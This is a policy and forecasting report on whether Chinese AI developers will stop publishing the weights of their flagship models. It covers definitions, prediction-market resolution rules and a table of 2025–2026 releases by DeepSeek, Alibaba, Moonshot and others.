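# Will Chinese AI Developers Withhold Frontier Model Weights? Forecasts, Warning Signs and the Record Since DeepSeek-R1

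## Open weights, flagship models and what withholding means

A large language model's behaviour depends on its weights (or parameters), a very large set of numbers that the developer sets by training. The developer can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access to the model, or publish them for anyone to download. American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic mostly sell access. Since early 2025 most of the leading Chinese companies have published the weights of their strongest models, and for nearly as long observers have predicted that they would stop. "Stop" could mean several different events, so some terms need to be defined before discussing the forecast.

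### What a downloader gets

*Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025), a Stanford survey of Chinese developers, defines a model as open-weight if anyone may download, use and modify its weights for free. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) reserves "open source" for releases that also include the training data and code. Leading developers almost never release all three. *The State of Open Source AI* (Mozilla, 2026) lists sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. A model that a newspaper or Chinese official calls "open source" is nearly always only open-weight.

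The alternative is an API-only model. A customer's software sends text through an API (application programming interface) to the model on the developer's machines and receives an answer. The customer never holds the model, so the developer can raise the price, log the requests, refuse a customer or retire the model.

Someone who downloads the weights avoids all of that. They can run the model on their own hardware, keep their data in-house, train the model further on their own examples and, under most licences, pass the altered version on. They can also train away the refusals the developer built in. But they need enough hardware to run the model. DeepSeek-R1 has 671 billion parameters, and Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of machines to run at full capacity. So those who download a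 flagship are mostly companies, universities, governments and hosting businesses that rent out access. Individuals tend to use the smaller versions, some of which fit on a phone.

A developer cannot recall weights it has published. It has no way to delete other people's copies, and a permissive licence lets every recipient distribute more. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a US congressional commission, reports that by March 2026 other people had built over 100,000 derivative models on Alibaba's Qwen family alone. A company can take down its own download page, and a government can order it to, but the copies elsewhere would remain. Withholding therefore affects only future models. R1 would still be available the day after a total ban, though it would gradually matter less as newer models overtook it.

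### DeepSeek-R1 and the companies involved

DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou, published R1 on 20 January 2025 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in use. R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Its quality and low running cost surprised investors so much that the chip maker Nvidia lost more market value in a single day than any other company in US stock market history.

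People began asking almost at once how long DeepSeek could keep releasing its weights. The company had little or no direct state support and was giving away something that markets had just treated as strategically important, and Beijing had noticed. Premier Li Qiang invited its founder, Liang Wenfeng, to a government symposium, and later reports described travel restrictions on some of its executives. Meinhardt and colleagues recount both events, point to the crackdown on Chinese technology platforms that began in late 2020, and warn that official support for open weights may not continue. Webster traces speculation about a forced end to open releases back to R1, and observed in August 2026 that the releases had continued.

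Eight companies matter most:

- DeepSeek is a private startup that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer, which still funds it.
- Alibaba, the e-commerce group and China's leading cloud provider, makes the Qwen models.
- Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup with Alibaba and Tencent among its backers, makes Kimi.
- Z.ai makes GLM. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in 2019 as Zhipu AI, and CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, describes it as the first major Chinese AI developer to go public (in Hong Kong, on 8 January 2026).
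- MiniMax, which sells models under its own name, has also listed in Hong Kong.
- ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, makes Doubao.
- Baidu, the search company, makes Ernie. Its chief executive was among China's loudest advocates of closed models until June 2025, when Baidu published the weights of Ernie 4.5.
- Tencent, which runs WeChat, develops its own models and has invested in Moonshot and Z.ai.

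These companies gain different things from openness. Alibaba owns the data centres to serve its own users and would like them as cloud customers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai have far fewer chips, so outside hosts help by serving users these companies would struggle to serve while training their next models. Other things being equal, a cloud owner will probably be tempted to withhold weights earlier than a startup.

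### The gap to the leading American models

By the most recent general measures, the best Chinese open-weight models are about three to four months behind the best American ones. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier. It takes an open-weight model's score and counts back to the date when proprietary models had reached it.

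The gap measured on a single day depends heavily on who released a model last, so an average is a useful check. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, found that the best open-weight models from any country had lagged the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its older comparison, which runs from 2023 to the end of 2025, found that Chinese models lagged American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The gap appears to have narrowed, though the two comparisons cover slightly different sets of models.

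Some estimates of the lag are higher, including the one in Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. That estimate comes from an April 2026 test in which the American centre used its own aggregate measure, and Moonshot and Z.ai have since released newer models. The gap also varies by skill. Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models at front-end coding when it launched in July 2026, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but British and American government testers placed it well below the leading systems at cyber tasks. Barry finds a similar lag for Z.ai's GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

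The cyber gap may matter more for forecasting whether Chinese developers will withhold weights. Webster thinks it entirely possible that models' hacking ability will one day lead Beijing to impose controls. He adds that a country somewhat behind can watch for trouble in American models first and block its own releases in time. A six-month lag would give Beijing more time to do this than a three-month lag.

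The gap could also widen for reasons unrelated to openness. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said Moonshot's interval between major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost its overseas computing power. A US rule restricting such access took effect on 19 November. American companies have also become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on a stronger model's answers.

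### What counts as withholding

A developer's flagship is the most capable model it offers to the public on a given date. Withholding means offering a flagship to the public but not publishing its weights within 90 days of launch, unless another period is given. The release lag is the number of days between the public launch and the publication of the weights.

A delayed model does not count as withheld if nobody outside the company can use it. Z.ai planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because of the safeguards against distillation, The Business Times reported. Paying customers can't use the model either, so Z.ai is not giving them anything it withholds from downloaders. Tencent's next model is also late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026). Forecasters who count such delays as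 closure will mistake chip shortages for decisions to withhold weights.

Kimi K3 shows why the waiting period is needed. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives the model's launch date as 16 July and the planned release date for its weights as 27 July. K3 was API-only for those eleven days, so anyone who scored the question on 20 July would have recorded it as a closed flagship. By mid-August, Webster listed K3 among the openly distributed models.

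The word "flagship" is hard to apply. In July 2025 Alibaba published the weights of a Qwen3 reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, and in September it offered the much larger Qwen3-Max only through its API. Judged by size and marketing, Qwen3-Max was the flagship, and Alibaba was withholding it. But the open model scores 145.26 on Epoch AI's index and Qwen3-Max scores 145.28, so by that measure downloaders had lost almost nothing.

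The definition also misses the case where a company trains a stronger model and uses it only internally. Outsiders usually can't observe such a model, so it couldn't be used to settle a forecast question anyway.

### Who makes the decision

A company may withhold a model's weights for commercial reasons, for safety reasons or because the state orders it to. Different evidence bears on each of these decisions, and they differ in how many companies they affect and how easily they can be reversed.

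Alibaba is a clear Chinese example of a developer withholding weights for commercial reasons. In 2026 it offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster considers business strategy the most likely explanation, given Alibaba's cloud business. Alibaba went back to publishing the weights of its "Max" models with Qwen 3.8. The government had no visible role in either decision. Forecasting a similar move would involve looking at revenue, cloud capacity and what competitors release for free.

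A safety decision would look more like Anthropic's handling of Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Anthropic first restricted it to organisations it trusted, and later made a less capable version for the public. Webster accepts that Chinese companies could also decide that some models are unsafe to publish, but gives no example of one doing so. Kimi K3 is mild evidence against this. The government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits, and Moonshot published it regardless.

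Webster has no doubt that Beijing can stop companies from releasing weights, "whether through legal or other means", and infers from its inaction that officials did not see DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. He expects them to step in only when security risks they cannot mitigate outweigh the economic and reputational benefits of release. The "other means" could be as simple as a phone call, while a formal order might come as a licensing rule. The Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026.

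That last possibility makes causes hard to identify from outside. A company privately told to withhold weights might well call it a product decision, and Webster's account of Alibaba's motives is an inference. Forecasting the event and its cause separately is safer, since observers can verify that weights are unreleased without knowing why.

### Partial closure

Meinhardt and colleagues describe release as a gradient, from models that only the developer can use to models that anyone can download under various licence terms. A company can restrict access to its models further without closing them completely.

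| Form | What outsiders get | Is it withholding? |
|---|---|---|
| Full closure | API access and no weights for any new model | Yes, after 90 days |
| Late weights | API access first, the download later | Only if the release lag exceeds 90 days |
| Smaller versions only | Weights for lesser models, API access to the flagship | Yes, for the flagship |
| Restrictive licence | The flagship's weights, with limits on use or hosting | No, but worth tracking separately |

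Delayed weight releases can leave downloaders further behind than the table suggests. If downloaders are already 93 days behind the American frontier and a developer then holds its weights for 90 days, they end up about six months behind, but the delay does not count as withholding under the definition. A gradual increase in the delay from 11 days to 80 would be a real change in policy that a yes-or-no question would miss.

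Licences raise a different problem because careful people classify them differently. Moonshot published Kimi K2 under a modified MIT licence that requires attribution from any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue. Meinhardt and colleagues call this permissive, while noting that some think it counter to the spirit of open source. Epoch AI classifies the later K2 Thinking as "restricted use". Meinhardt and colleagues also found that Chinese licences became looser between 2024 and 2025. Licences tightened somewhat in 2026, when Moonshot and then Alibaba sought a share of revenue from outside companies that host their models. Anyone can still download those weights, but companies that serve them to others face more restrictions than before.

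### One company or all of China

"China closes" and "a Chinese company closes a model" can have wildly different probabilities, and the arithmetic is worth doing once. Take the five developers that Luong lists as China's top open labs: DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of withholding a flagship for commercial reasons in a given year, independently of the others, and that there is a 3% chance of a state order that stops all five. Then

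$$P(\text{at least one withholds}) = 1 - 0.97 \times 0.9^5 \approx 43\%$$

$$P(\text{all five withhold}) = 0.03 + 0.97 \times 0.1^5 \approx 3\%$$

Without the state order, the first figure barely changes, to 41%, while the second drops to one in 100,000. On these assumptions, the answer for one company depends almost entirely on business considerations, and the answer for China on the government. Evidence that should change one estimate may therefore barely affect the other.

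The five companies' decisions are not independent. A shortage of chips or money would affect several of them at once, and if one closed and benefited, the others might copy it. So far, though, competition has encouraged openness. Meinhardt and colleagues say the success of permissively licensed models has put pressure on developers to release openly, and they cite Baidu's reversal. So the chance of all five closing for commercial reasons is higher than one in 100,000, but it would probably take a series of visible steps.

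Downloaders lose less when one Chinese company withholds its flagship than they would if all of them did. In the year that Alibaba kept back its best Qwen 3.6 model, they could still get DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. If every Chinese company withheld its flagship, they would have to keep using older Chinese weights or turn to developers elsewhere. By Raschka's count, Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind the proprietary frontier on 3 December 2026, 84 days further behind than Kimi K3.1 Pro.

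## How to word a forecast so that it can be resolved

Nobody can score the forecast "China will stop releasing open weights" until someone writes down what would count as stopping. These rules, called resolution criteria, often differ from what the question seems to mean. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's Supreme Leader would lose power. Its rules also covered his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", so read literally, they might count him as losing power if he got stuck in an elevator. In questions about AI models, the ambiguous words are "best", "released" and "open".

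A forecast is easier to resolve if it says in advance which near misses won't count. State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* predicts that a major AI lab will return to open-sourcing frontier models to win over the US administration. It rules out gpt-oss, the open-weight models OpenAI published in August 2025, because they predate the prediction and are a tier below the frontier.

Most of the worked examples come from prediction markets, where traders buy shares that pay out if an event happens. A price of 61 cents on the dollar implies a probability of about 61%. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money. Manifold uses a play currency called mana (Ṁ) and lets anyone write a question. Metaculus collects probability estimates without any trading.

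### What the rules have to settle

A forecast first has to specify which developers it covers. A question about "any Chinese company" needs a definition of "Chinese", and the forecasting platform RAND Forecasting Initiative has a usable one. An organisation qualifies if it is headquartered in mainland China, if it does most of its language-model work there, or if mainland owners hold or control at least half of it. A company that moved its head office to Singapore but kept its engineers in Beijing would still count. For most purposes a list of named developers is better, because under the broad definition an obscure lab's decision could settle the question.

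The rules can identify a developer's best model by its name, the developer's own description or a benchmark score. Polymarket's *Next DeepSeek Pro released by...?* uses the name: the model must belong to DeepSeek's core series, have "DeepSeek" and "Pro" in its identifier, and be newer than V4-Pro-0813. If DeepSeek drops its product tiers, a single successor that replaces the flagship in the API counts. Names are easy to check, but the company chooses them. Scores depend less on marketing, but they arrive later and can be too close to separate two models; for example, Alibaba's API-only Qwen3-Max beat its open counterpart by 0.02 points on Epoch AI's index.

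The rules also need to allow for a release lag, since three flagships launched as API-only models within a month in the summer of 2026:

- During Kimi K3's eleven API-only days, Moonshot ran a countdown to the weights on its download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, recorded their arrival on the promised day.
- Alibaba launched Qwen3.8-Max on 3 August and promised the weights for the following week, according to Arkolith's *Qwen3.8-Max Puts Open Weights on a Clock*.
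- DeepSeek put V4 Pro 0813 on its API with no obvious announcement. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, could not at first confirm that the weights would follow, guessed that they would, and later updated his post to say they had.

A 30-day limit would have been long enough for K3, and the forecast could be resolved two months sooner than with a 90-day limit. The longer limit is safer if the forecast is meant to detect a change of policy rather than a slow upload.

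Licences are easier to handle if the rules separate access to the weights from permission to use them. Bayesian's Manifold question *When will OpenAI release an open source model?* counts a model with commercial restrictions as long as users can get all the weights. A stricter rule that accepted only standard licences such as MIT would have excluded Qwen3.8-Max. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* reports that Alibaba published the model's weights under a custom licence. The looser rule is the right one for someone asking whether a university can still download and study the best Chinese model. A hosting company that wants to sell access to the model probably needs the stricter rule.

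A question's dates should match the claim. If someone predicts that a company will start withholding its frontier weights within 12 months, the question should cover models launched in those 12 months and stay open until the time allowed for releasing the last model's weights has passed.

If the developer launches nothing, the question writer can count this as continued openness, annul the question and return everyone's stake, or pay out at the market price. The choice matters more when chip shortages are delaying models, as they were in late 2026. Annulling seems fairest for a question about a single company, because delaying a model is different from withholding its weights.

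### Mowshowitz's market on DeepSeek

The most direct attempt to turn the closure prediction into a bet is Manifold's *DeepSeek open-source frontier model after 3/23/25?*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, set it up in response to the policy analyst Dean Ball's estimate that DeepSeek would stop releasing open models within "12 months, max". The market drew 25 traders and Ṁ9,500 of trading. Mowshowitz considered most of the choices above when he wrote its rules.

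The question could resolve YES only if DeepSeek released a model between 23 March 2025 and 23 March 2027 and published its weights within three months. The model had to be "clearly their best publicly available model in terms of output quality". It also had to be either plausibly a frontier model or a substantial advance on the best open weights from any developer.

The market would resolve NO if DeepSeek released its best model, however far from the frontier, and did not publish the weights within three months. Setting a higher bar for YES is sensible, because a modest open release is weak evidence that DeepSeek would give away something valuable, whereas a company that withholds even a modest best model has clearly changed its policy. But it also means that some releases would not resolve the market, such as an open model that was DeepSeek's best but trailed other companies' open models.

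Mowshowitz added that he would not wait the three months if DeepSeek made its intention to withhold clear. This saves time, but a stated intention is weaker evidence than weights that are still unavailable on day 90, because a company can change its mind. If neither condition was met by the time the market closed, he would pay out at what he judged to be the fair market price. He would settle any dispute he was unsure about with a Twitter poll.

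A dispute soon arose when DeepSeek published R1-0528, an update to R1, with its weights on 28 May 2025. A trader called TotalVerb suspected that it would count, perhaps after a wait to see how it ranked on LMArena, a site where users vote between anonymous models' answers. Mowshowitz replied that DeepSeek was calling it a "minor trial upgrade" and that it was too early to know. Another trader argued that the announcement's wording should not matter. By that trader's figures, open models had been about ten percentage points behind the closed frontier on two hard question sets, and R1-0528 had cut the gap to about two.

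The benchmark argument was stronger under rules that refer to output quality. DeepLearning.AI's *Next-Level DeepSeek-R1* reported that the update led all open models and approached OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Mowshowitz resolved the market to YES on 13 June. He does not seem to have thought the model was a big event, since Gwern Branwen's *‘DeepSeek’ directory* lists a post of his from that year titled *DeepSeek-R1-0528 Did Not Have a Moment*. A model can meet the condition "substantially advances the open weights SotA" (state of the art) even if few people care about it.

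The larger problem was the window's start date. The market resolved 82 days after the window opened, on DeepSeek's first qualifying release, with more than nine of Ball's 12 months still to run. If DeepSeek had stopped releasing weights in July 2025, Ball would have been right, but the market would still have resolved YES. Mowshowitz called this an "off by one" error and linked to a new market shifted by a year. He had presumably meant to start the window on 23 March 2026, when Ball's 12 months ran out.

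Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that DeepSeek releases five flagships in a year and has a 5% chance of withholding each one, independently of the others. Then

$$P(\text{first flagship withheld}) = 5\%$$

$$P(\text{at least one of five withheld}) = 1 - 0.95^5 \approx 23\%$$

A trader who believed this should have paid about 95 cents for a YES share in Mowshowitz's market, despite thinking there was nearly a one in four chance that DeepSeek would withhold a flagship during the year. Reading the price as a 95% chance that DeepSeek would stay open all year would be a serious mistake.

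Shifting the window by a year fixes most of this. If the other clauses stayed the same, the first release to consider would have been DeepSeek-V4-Pro on 24 April 2026. *DeepSeek V4* (Willison, 2026) describes it as probably the largest open-weight model at the time, under a standard MIT licence. Its release contradicts a 12-month limit, which R1-0528's could not. A YES would have been reasonable but open to argument, since Willison's headline described the model as "almost on the frontier" and the US government's testers put it eight months behind. The new market would still have missed a closure if DeepSeek had withheld a flagship in the autumn of 2025 and gone back to publishing in April 2026.

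### Questions that only ask about access

Traders have put far more money into markets on when DeepSeek's next model would appear. The rules of these markets never mention open weights, though the markets look relevant because DeepSeek publishes its weights.

Polymarket's question on R2, the expected successor to R1, would have resolved YES if DeepSeek made the model "available to the general public" by 30 April 2025. An open beta or an open waiting list was enough, and an API-only release would also have counted. Struct, a site that records Polymarket trades, shows 614 traders and a volume of $216,000, with the last trades pricing NO at 99.9 cents. That price was a correct forecast that R2 would not arrive in time, but not a forecast of whether DeepSeek would withhold the weights.

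The V4 questions used the same test. Struct counts 1,648 traders and $991,000 for the 15 March 2026 deadline alone, about 66 times as many traders as in Mowshowitz's market. The earliest deadline, 31 January, drew only 47 traders and $12,000 by Struct's count. Accrue's *DeepSeek V4 released by...?* puts the total across nine V4 markets at $1.3 million.

Traders were not especially good at predicting the timing either. Polymarket's price for a launch by 15 April stood at 61.5% at one point, according to *DeepSeek V4 released by April 15?*, and DeepSeek missed the deadline by nine days. Prices in Manifold's *Will DeepSeek release V4 in March 2026?* varied even more. Early in the month, one trader bought YES at 80%, citing several reports of an imminent launch. As rumoured dates passed, others bet on NO at 64% and then 48%. The price rose again to 78% after two purchases of Ṁ200 each, though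 a trader who took the other side could not connect the rise to any news. It later fell to 10%. The market had 32 traders, so a 30-point jump may reflect just one trader's confidence.

Questions about V4 also differed on which model counted, a problem unrelated to weights. In March there was talk of a smaller model called V4-Lite. The creator of the Manifold question ruled that V4-Lite alone would not count. But in a bigger Manifold market covering the same month, *March 2026 AI model releases*, a clarification allowed V4-Lite to count as V4. That market had V4-Lite at 94% and the full V4 at 59%, so the probability of "V4 in March" could differ by 35 points depending on which model the name covered.

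Polymarket tightened its later rules, as Struct's copy of the 21 March question shows. They excluded Lite and Mini versions, and "experimental or preview releases" that DeepSeek did not position as its new flagship. DeepSeek then launched V4 as two models that it labelled previews. By Struct's count, a further $273,000 was bet on the 15 May deadline. V4-Pro was plainly the successor to V3, so the qualification about positioning favours YES, but a trader who missed that qualification would have bet NO.

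Polymarket's question on the next "Pro" model, which opened on 14 August 2026, deals with several of these problems. It covers dated builds, decimal versions and new generations, and a model that appears on DeepSeek's website without an announcement also counts. Early trading put the chance of a launch at 50% by 31 October and 61% by 30 November, on a total volume of $259. But public access is still the only test, so if DeepSeek launched a V5-Pro and never published the weights, the rules would treat it exactly like V4-Pro.

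The same is true of Polymarket's *Kimi K3 released by…?*, which had about $39,700 of trading and gave an 11% chance of a launch by 30 June. Under its "general public" rule, K3 counted as released on 16 July, although nobody could download its weights yet.

### Other questions on Chinese and open models

The other questions about Chinese AI on Kalshi and Polymarket tend to concern rank, and a closed Chinese model could win any of the following bets. Polymarket traders put $250,000 into whether a Chinese model would top LMArena's Chatbot Arena leaderboard by 30 June 2026, according to Accrue's *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?*. Kalshi's version, which runs to the end of the year, stood at 12% on Solflare's *Will a Chinese AI model be #1 this year?*. Polymarket accepts a tie for first place, while Kalshi accepts one only if all the tied models are Chinese. ClearMarket's *Will a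 Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* also shows 12%, on a volume of $22,000.

The Metaculus question *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) covered several years separately and drew 126 forecasters. It resolved NO for 2024 and YES for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the 2026 part. Asking about a fixed date has an advantage over asking about the next release, because an early YES doesn't settle the later years. But the question wasn't limited to Chinese models, so it would still have resolved YES if Chinese developers had withheld their weights while an American company had an open frontier model on that date.

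A few Manifold questions do require the weights to be released, but they have had very little trading. *Will we see an open source LLM model better than Opus 4.5* excludes API-only models and stood at 75%, with six traders. For the end of 2025, *What organization will have an OPEN model top the LLM leaderboards* listed Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and "Other" at exactly 25% each, as one would expect if nobody had expressed a view. Under its fallback rule, any licence that LMArena doesn't label "Proprietary" counts as open.

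Thinly traded markets can also leave a mistaken premise uncorrected. In Manifold's *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, 15 traders had left the price at 74%. One of them objected that no such gap had existed through most of 2024 or at any time in 2025, and Epoch AI's finding that the gap averaged four months in 2026 supports the objection. No market price is therefore worth using to estimate whether Chinese developers will withhold their weights, so that probability has to come from other evidence.

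### A model question

The following question is about a single developer in 2027 and can be asked separately about DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai.

> Will [developer] launch a flagship between 1 January and 31 December 2027 and leave its weights unpublished 90 days later?

- The flagship is the general-purpose model that the developer's release note or API documentation presents as its most capable on launch day. If neither singles one out, it is the model with the highest score on Epoch AI's index 30 days after launch. A preview counts if the public can use it.
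- The 90 days start when any member of the public can first use the model, including through an API.
- "Published" means that people outside China can download the complete weights without case-by-case approval. A smaller version does not count. The weights of a newer model do, if the developer presents it as stronger and publishes them within the same 90 days.
- The licence does not affect the answer. Forecasters who care about it should ask a second question.
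- Promises and stated intentions do not resolve the question early.
- If the developer launches no flagship in 2027, the question is void.

The developer of a model launched on 31 December 2027 would have until 30 March 2028 to publish its weights. The clause about newer models is needed because DeepSeek has been releasing models about every two months. Without it, a developer that withheld one model's weights but published those of a better model three weeks later would count as having closed.

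In these questions, YES means that the developer withholds its weights, which is the reverse of what it means in Mowshowitz's market. An open release in February cannot end a question early. "At least one of the five withholds" resolves YES if any of the separate questions does, and "All five withhold" resolves YES only if every one of them does.

Alibaba's Max models show what difference the wording makes. Alibaba launched Qwen3-Max in September 2025 through its API and did not publish the weights. The following August it launched Qwen3.8-Max, which Arkolith describes as the first Max-class model whose weights the Qwen team planned to open, and the weights followed. Suppose that someone had opened three questions on 1 September 2025, all closing at the end of 2026:

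| Wording | Answer | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Will Alibaba make a new Max model available to the public? | YES, September 2025 | The API launch of Qwen3-Max |
| Will Alibaba publish the weights of a Max model? | YES, August 2026 | The weights of Qwen3.8-Max |
| Will Alibaba leave a flagship's weights unpublished for 90 days? | YES, December 2025 | The missing weights of Qwen3-Max |

All three answers are correct, but a reader who saw only the August result would conclude that Alibaba was open, and one who saw only the December result would conclude that it had closed. The September result doesn't support either conclusion.

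Under Mowshowitz's rules, the outcome would have depended on the meaning of "clearly". If Qwen3-Max was clearly Alibaba's best model, his market would have resolved NO in December 2025. If a lead of 0.02 points was too small to count as clear, the market would have stayed open, perhaps until Qwen3.8-Max resolved it YES. Before then, traders would also have had to argue about whether an open Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion parameters, listed in Qwen's release log under 16 February 2026, had overtaken Qwen3-Max.

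The model question avoids that argument by using what the developer calls its flagship, but it therefore counts Qwen3-Max as withheld despite the tiny gap. A second question can measure the gap: on 31 December 2027, how many points will separate the developer's best public model from its best downloadable one on Epoch AI's index? A yes-or-no question would give the same answer for Alibaba in 2025 and for a developer that withheld a flagship several points better than its best downloadable model, though the second case would be much more serious.

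## What Chinese developers released in 2025 and 2026

From R1's launch on 20 January 2025 to 5 December 2026, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax, Baidu and Tencent launched at least 44 flagship models whose release history is clear enough to count. They published the weights of 32 (73%) within 90 days of launch. ByteDance launched at least five flagships and published the weights of none. These figures depend a good deal on which models are counted, so the counting rule follows.

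### The counting rule

Each flagship gets one row. "Flagship" means the same as in the model question, so previews count if the public can use them. A new row starts when the developer announces a replacement under a new version number or date stamp. A chat model and a reasoning model launched on the same day share a row. Smaller versions don't count, and neither do models built only for coding, images or video.

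The launch date is the first day the public could use the model, and the weights date is the first day anyone could download all of it. If time zones put a launch on two dates, the launch date is the developer's own date.

Launch dates in the table that include a day come from a developer's announcement, a model card (the page that accompanies a set of published weights) or a report from the time. Those that give only a month are less reliable because they come from general knowledge of the market, and they are worth checking against the model card before settling a bet. After April 2026, the table is close to complete only for DeepSeek and Moonshot.

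A dash means that the developer did not disclose the figure or that it is unconfirmed.

| Flagship | Launch | Weights | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 20 Jan 2025 | Same day | 671B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 28 May 2025 | Same day | 671B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 21 Aug 2025 | Same day | 671B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 22 Sep 2025 | Same day | 671B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 29 Sep 2025 | Same day | 685B | MIT |
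| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1 Dec 2025 | Same day | 685B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (preview) | 24 Apr 2026 | Same day | 1.6T | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 13 Aug 2026 | Same day | 1.7T | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 10 Sep 2026 | Same day | 552B | MIT |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 | 17 Oct 2026 | Same day | 552B | MIT |
| Kimi K1.5 | Jan 2025 | None | – | – |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Same month | 1T | Modified MIT |
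| Kimi K2-0905 | Sep 2025 | Same month | 1T | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Nov 2025 | Same month | 1T | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K2.5 | Jan 2026 | Same month | 1T | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K2.6 | Apr 2026 | Same month | 1.1T | Modified MIT |
| Kimi K3 | 16 Jul 2026 | 27 Jul 2026 | 2.8T | Custom |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 23 Oct 2026 | By 5 Nov 2026 | 2.8T | – |

The other six developers have 33 rows, of which the shares below use 31.

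| Flagship | Launch | Weights | Parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba Qwen2.5-Max | Jan 2025 | None | – | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | Apr 2025 | Same month | 235B | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B-2507 | Jul 2025 | Same month | 235B | Apache 2.0 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max | Sep 2025 | None | Over 1T | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3-Max-Thinking | Jan 2026 | None | Over 1T | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3.5-397B | 16 Feb 2026 | Same day | 397B | Apache 2.0 |
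| Alibaba Qwen3.6-Max | Apr 2026 | None | – | – |
| Alibaba Qwen3.8-Max | 3 Aug 2026 | Aug 2026 | 2.4T | Custom |
| Z.ai GLM-4.5 | Jul 2025 | Same month | 355B | MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-4.6 | Sep 2025 | Same month | 355B | MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-4.7 | Dec 2025 | Same month | 355B | MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-5 | Feb 2026 | Same month | 744B | MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-5.1 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 | 754B | MIT |
| Z.ai GLM-5.2 (not counted) | By Jul 2026 | Open, undated | – | – |
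| Z.ai GLM-5.3 (not counted) | 2026 | Open, undated | – | – |
| MiniMax-M1 | Jun 2025 | Same month | 456B | Apache 2.0 |
| MiniMax-M2 | Oct 2025 | Same month | 230B | MIT |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | Dec 2025 | Same month | 230B | Modified MIT |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | Feb 2026 | Same month | 230B | Modified MIT |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | Mar 2026 | Apr 2026 | 230B | Custom |
| Baidu Ernie 4.5 and X1 | Mar 2025 | 4.5 only, 30 Jun 2025 | 424B | Apache 2.0 |
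| Baidu Ernie 4.5 Turbo and X1 Turbo | Apr 2025 | None | – | – |
| Baidu Ernie X1.1 | Sep 2025 | None | – | – |
| Baidu Ernie 5.0 | Nov 2025 | None | 2.4T | – |
| Tencent Hunyuan Turbo S | Feb 2025 | None | – | – |
| Tencent Hunyuan T1 | Mar 2025 | None | – | – |
| Tencent Hunyuan 2.0 | Dec 2025 | None | 406B | – |
| Tencent HY3 (preview) | Apr 2026 | Same month | 295B | – |
| ByteDance Doubao 1.5 Pro | Jan 2025 | None | – | – |
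| ByteDance Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro | Apr 2025 | None | – | – |
| ByteDance Doubao Seed 1.6 | Jun 2025 | None | – | – |
| ByteDance Doubao Seed 1.8 | Dec 2025 | None | – | – |
| ByteDance Doubao Seed 2.0 | Feb 2026 | None | – | – |

### Did every DeepSeek update come with weights?

DeepSeek released the weights for nearly all of its model updates since R1. Its *Change Log* (2026) has a dated entry for each update, but it covers changes to the API and doesn't record which models could be downloaded. The entry for R1-0528, for instance, lists benchmark gains and new functions, but the link to the weights is in a separate release notice. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 0528* gives the licence as MIT.

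The rest of DeepSeek's 2025 flagships also have open weights. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp* lists V3.2-Exp as open weights, along with DeepSeek's model of 21 August, which must be V3.1 given the date. DeepSeek linked to the weights of V3.1-Terminus in its announcement and did the same for V3.2-Exp a week later (DeepSeek, 2025).

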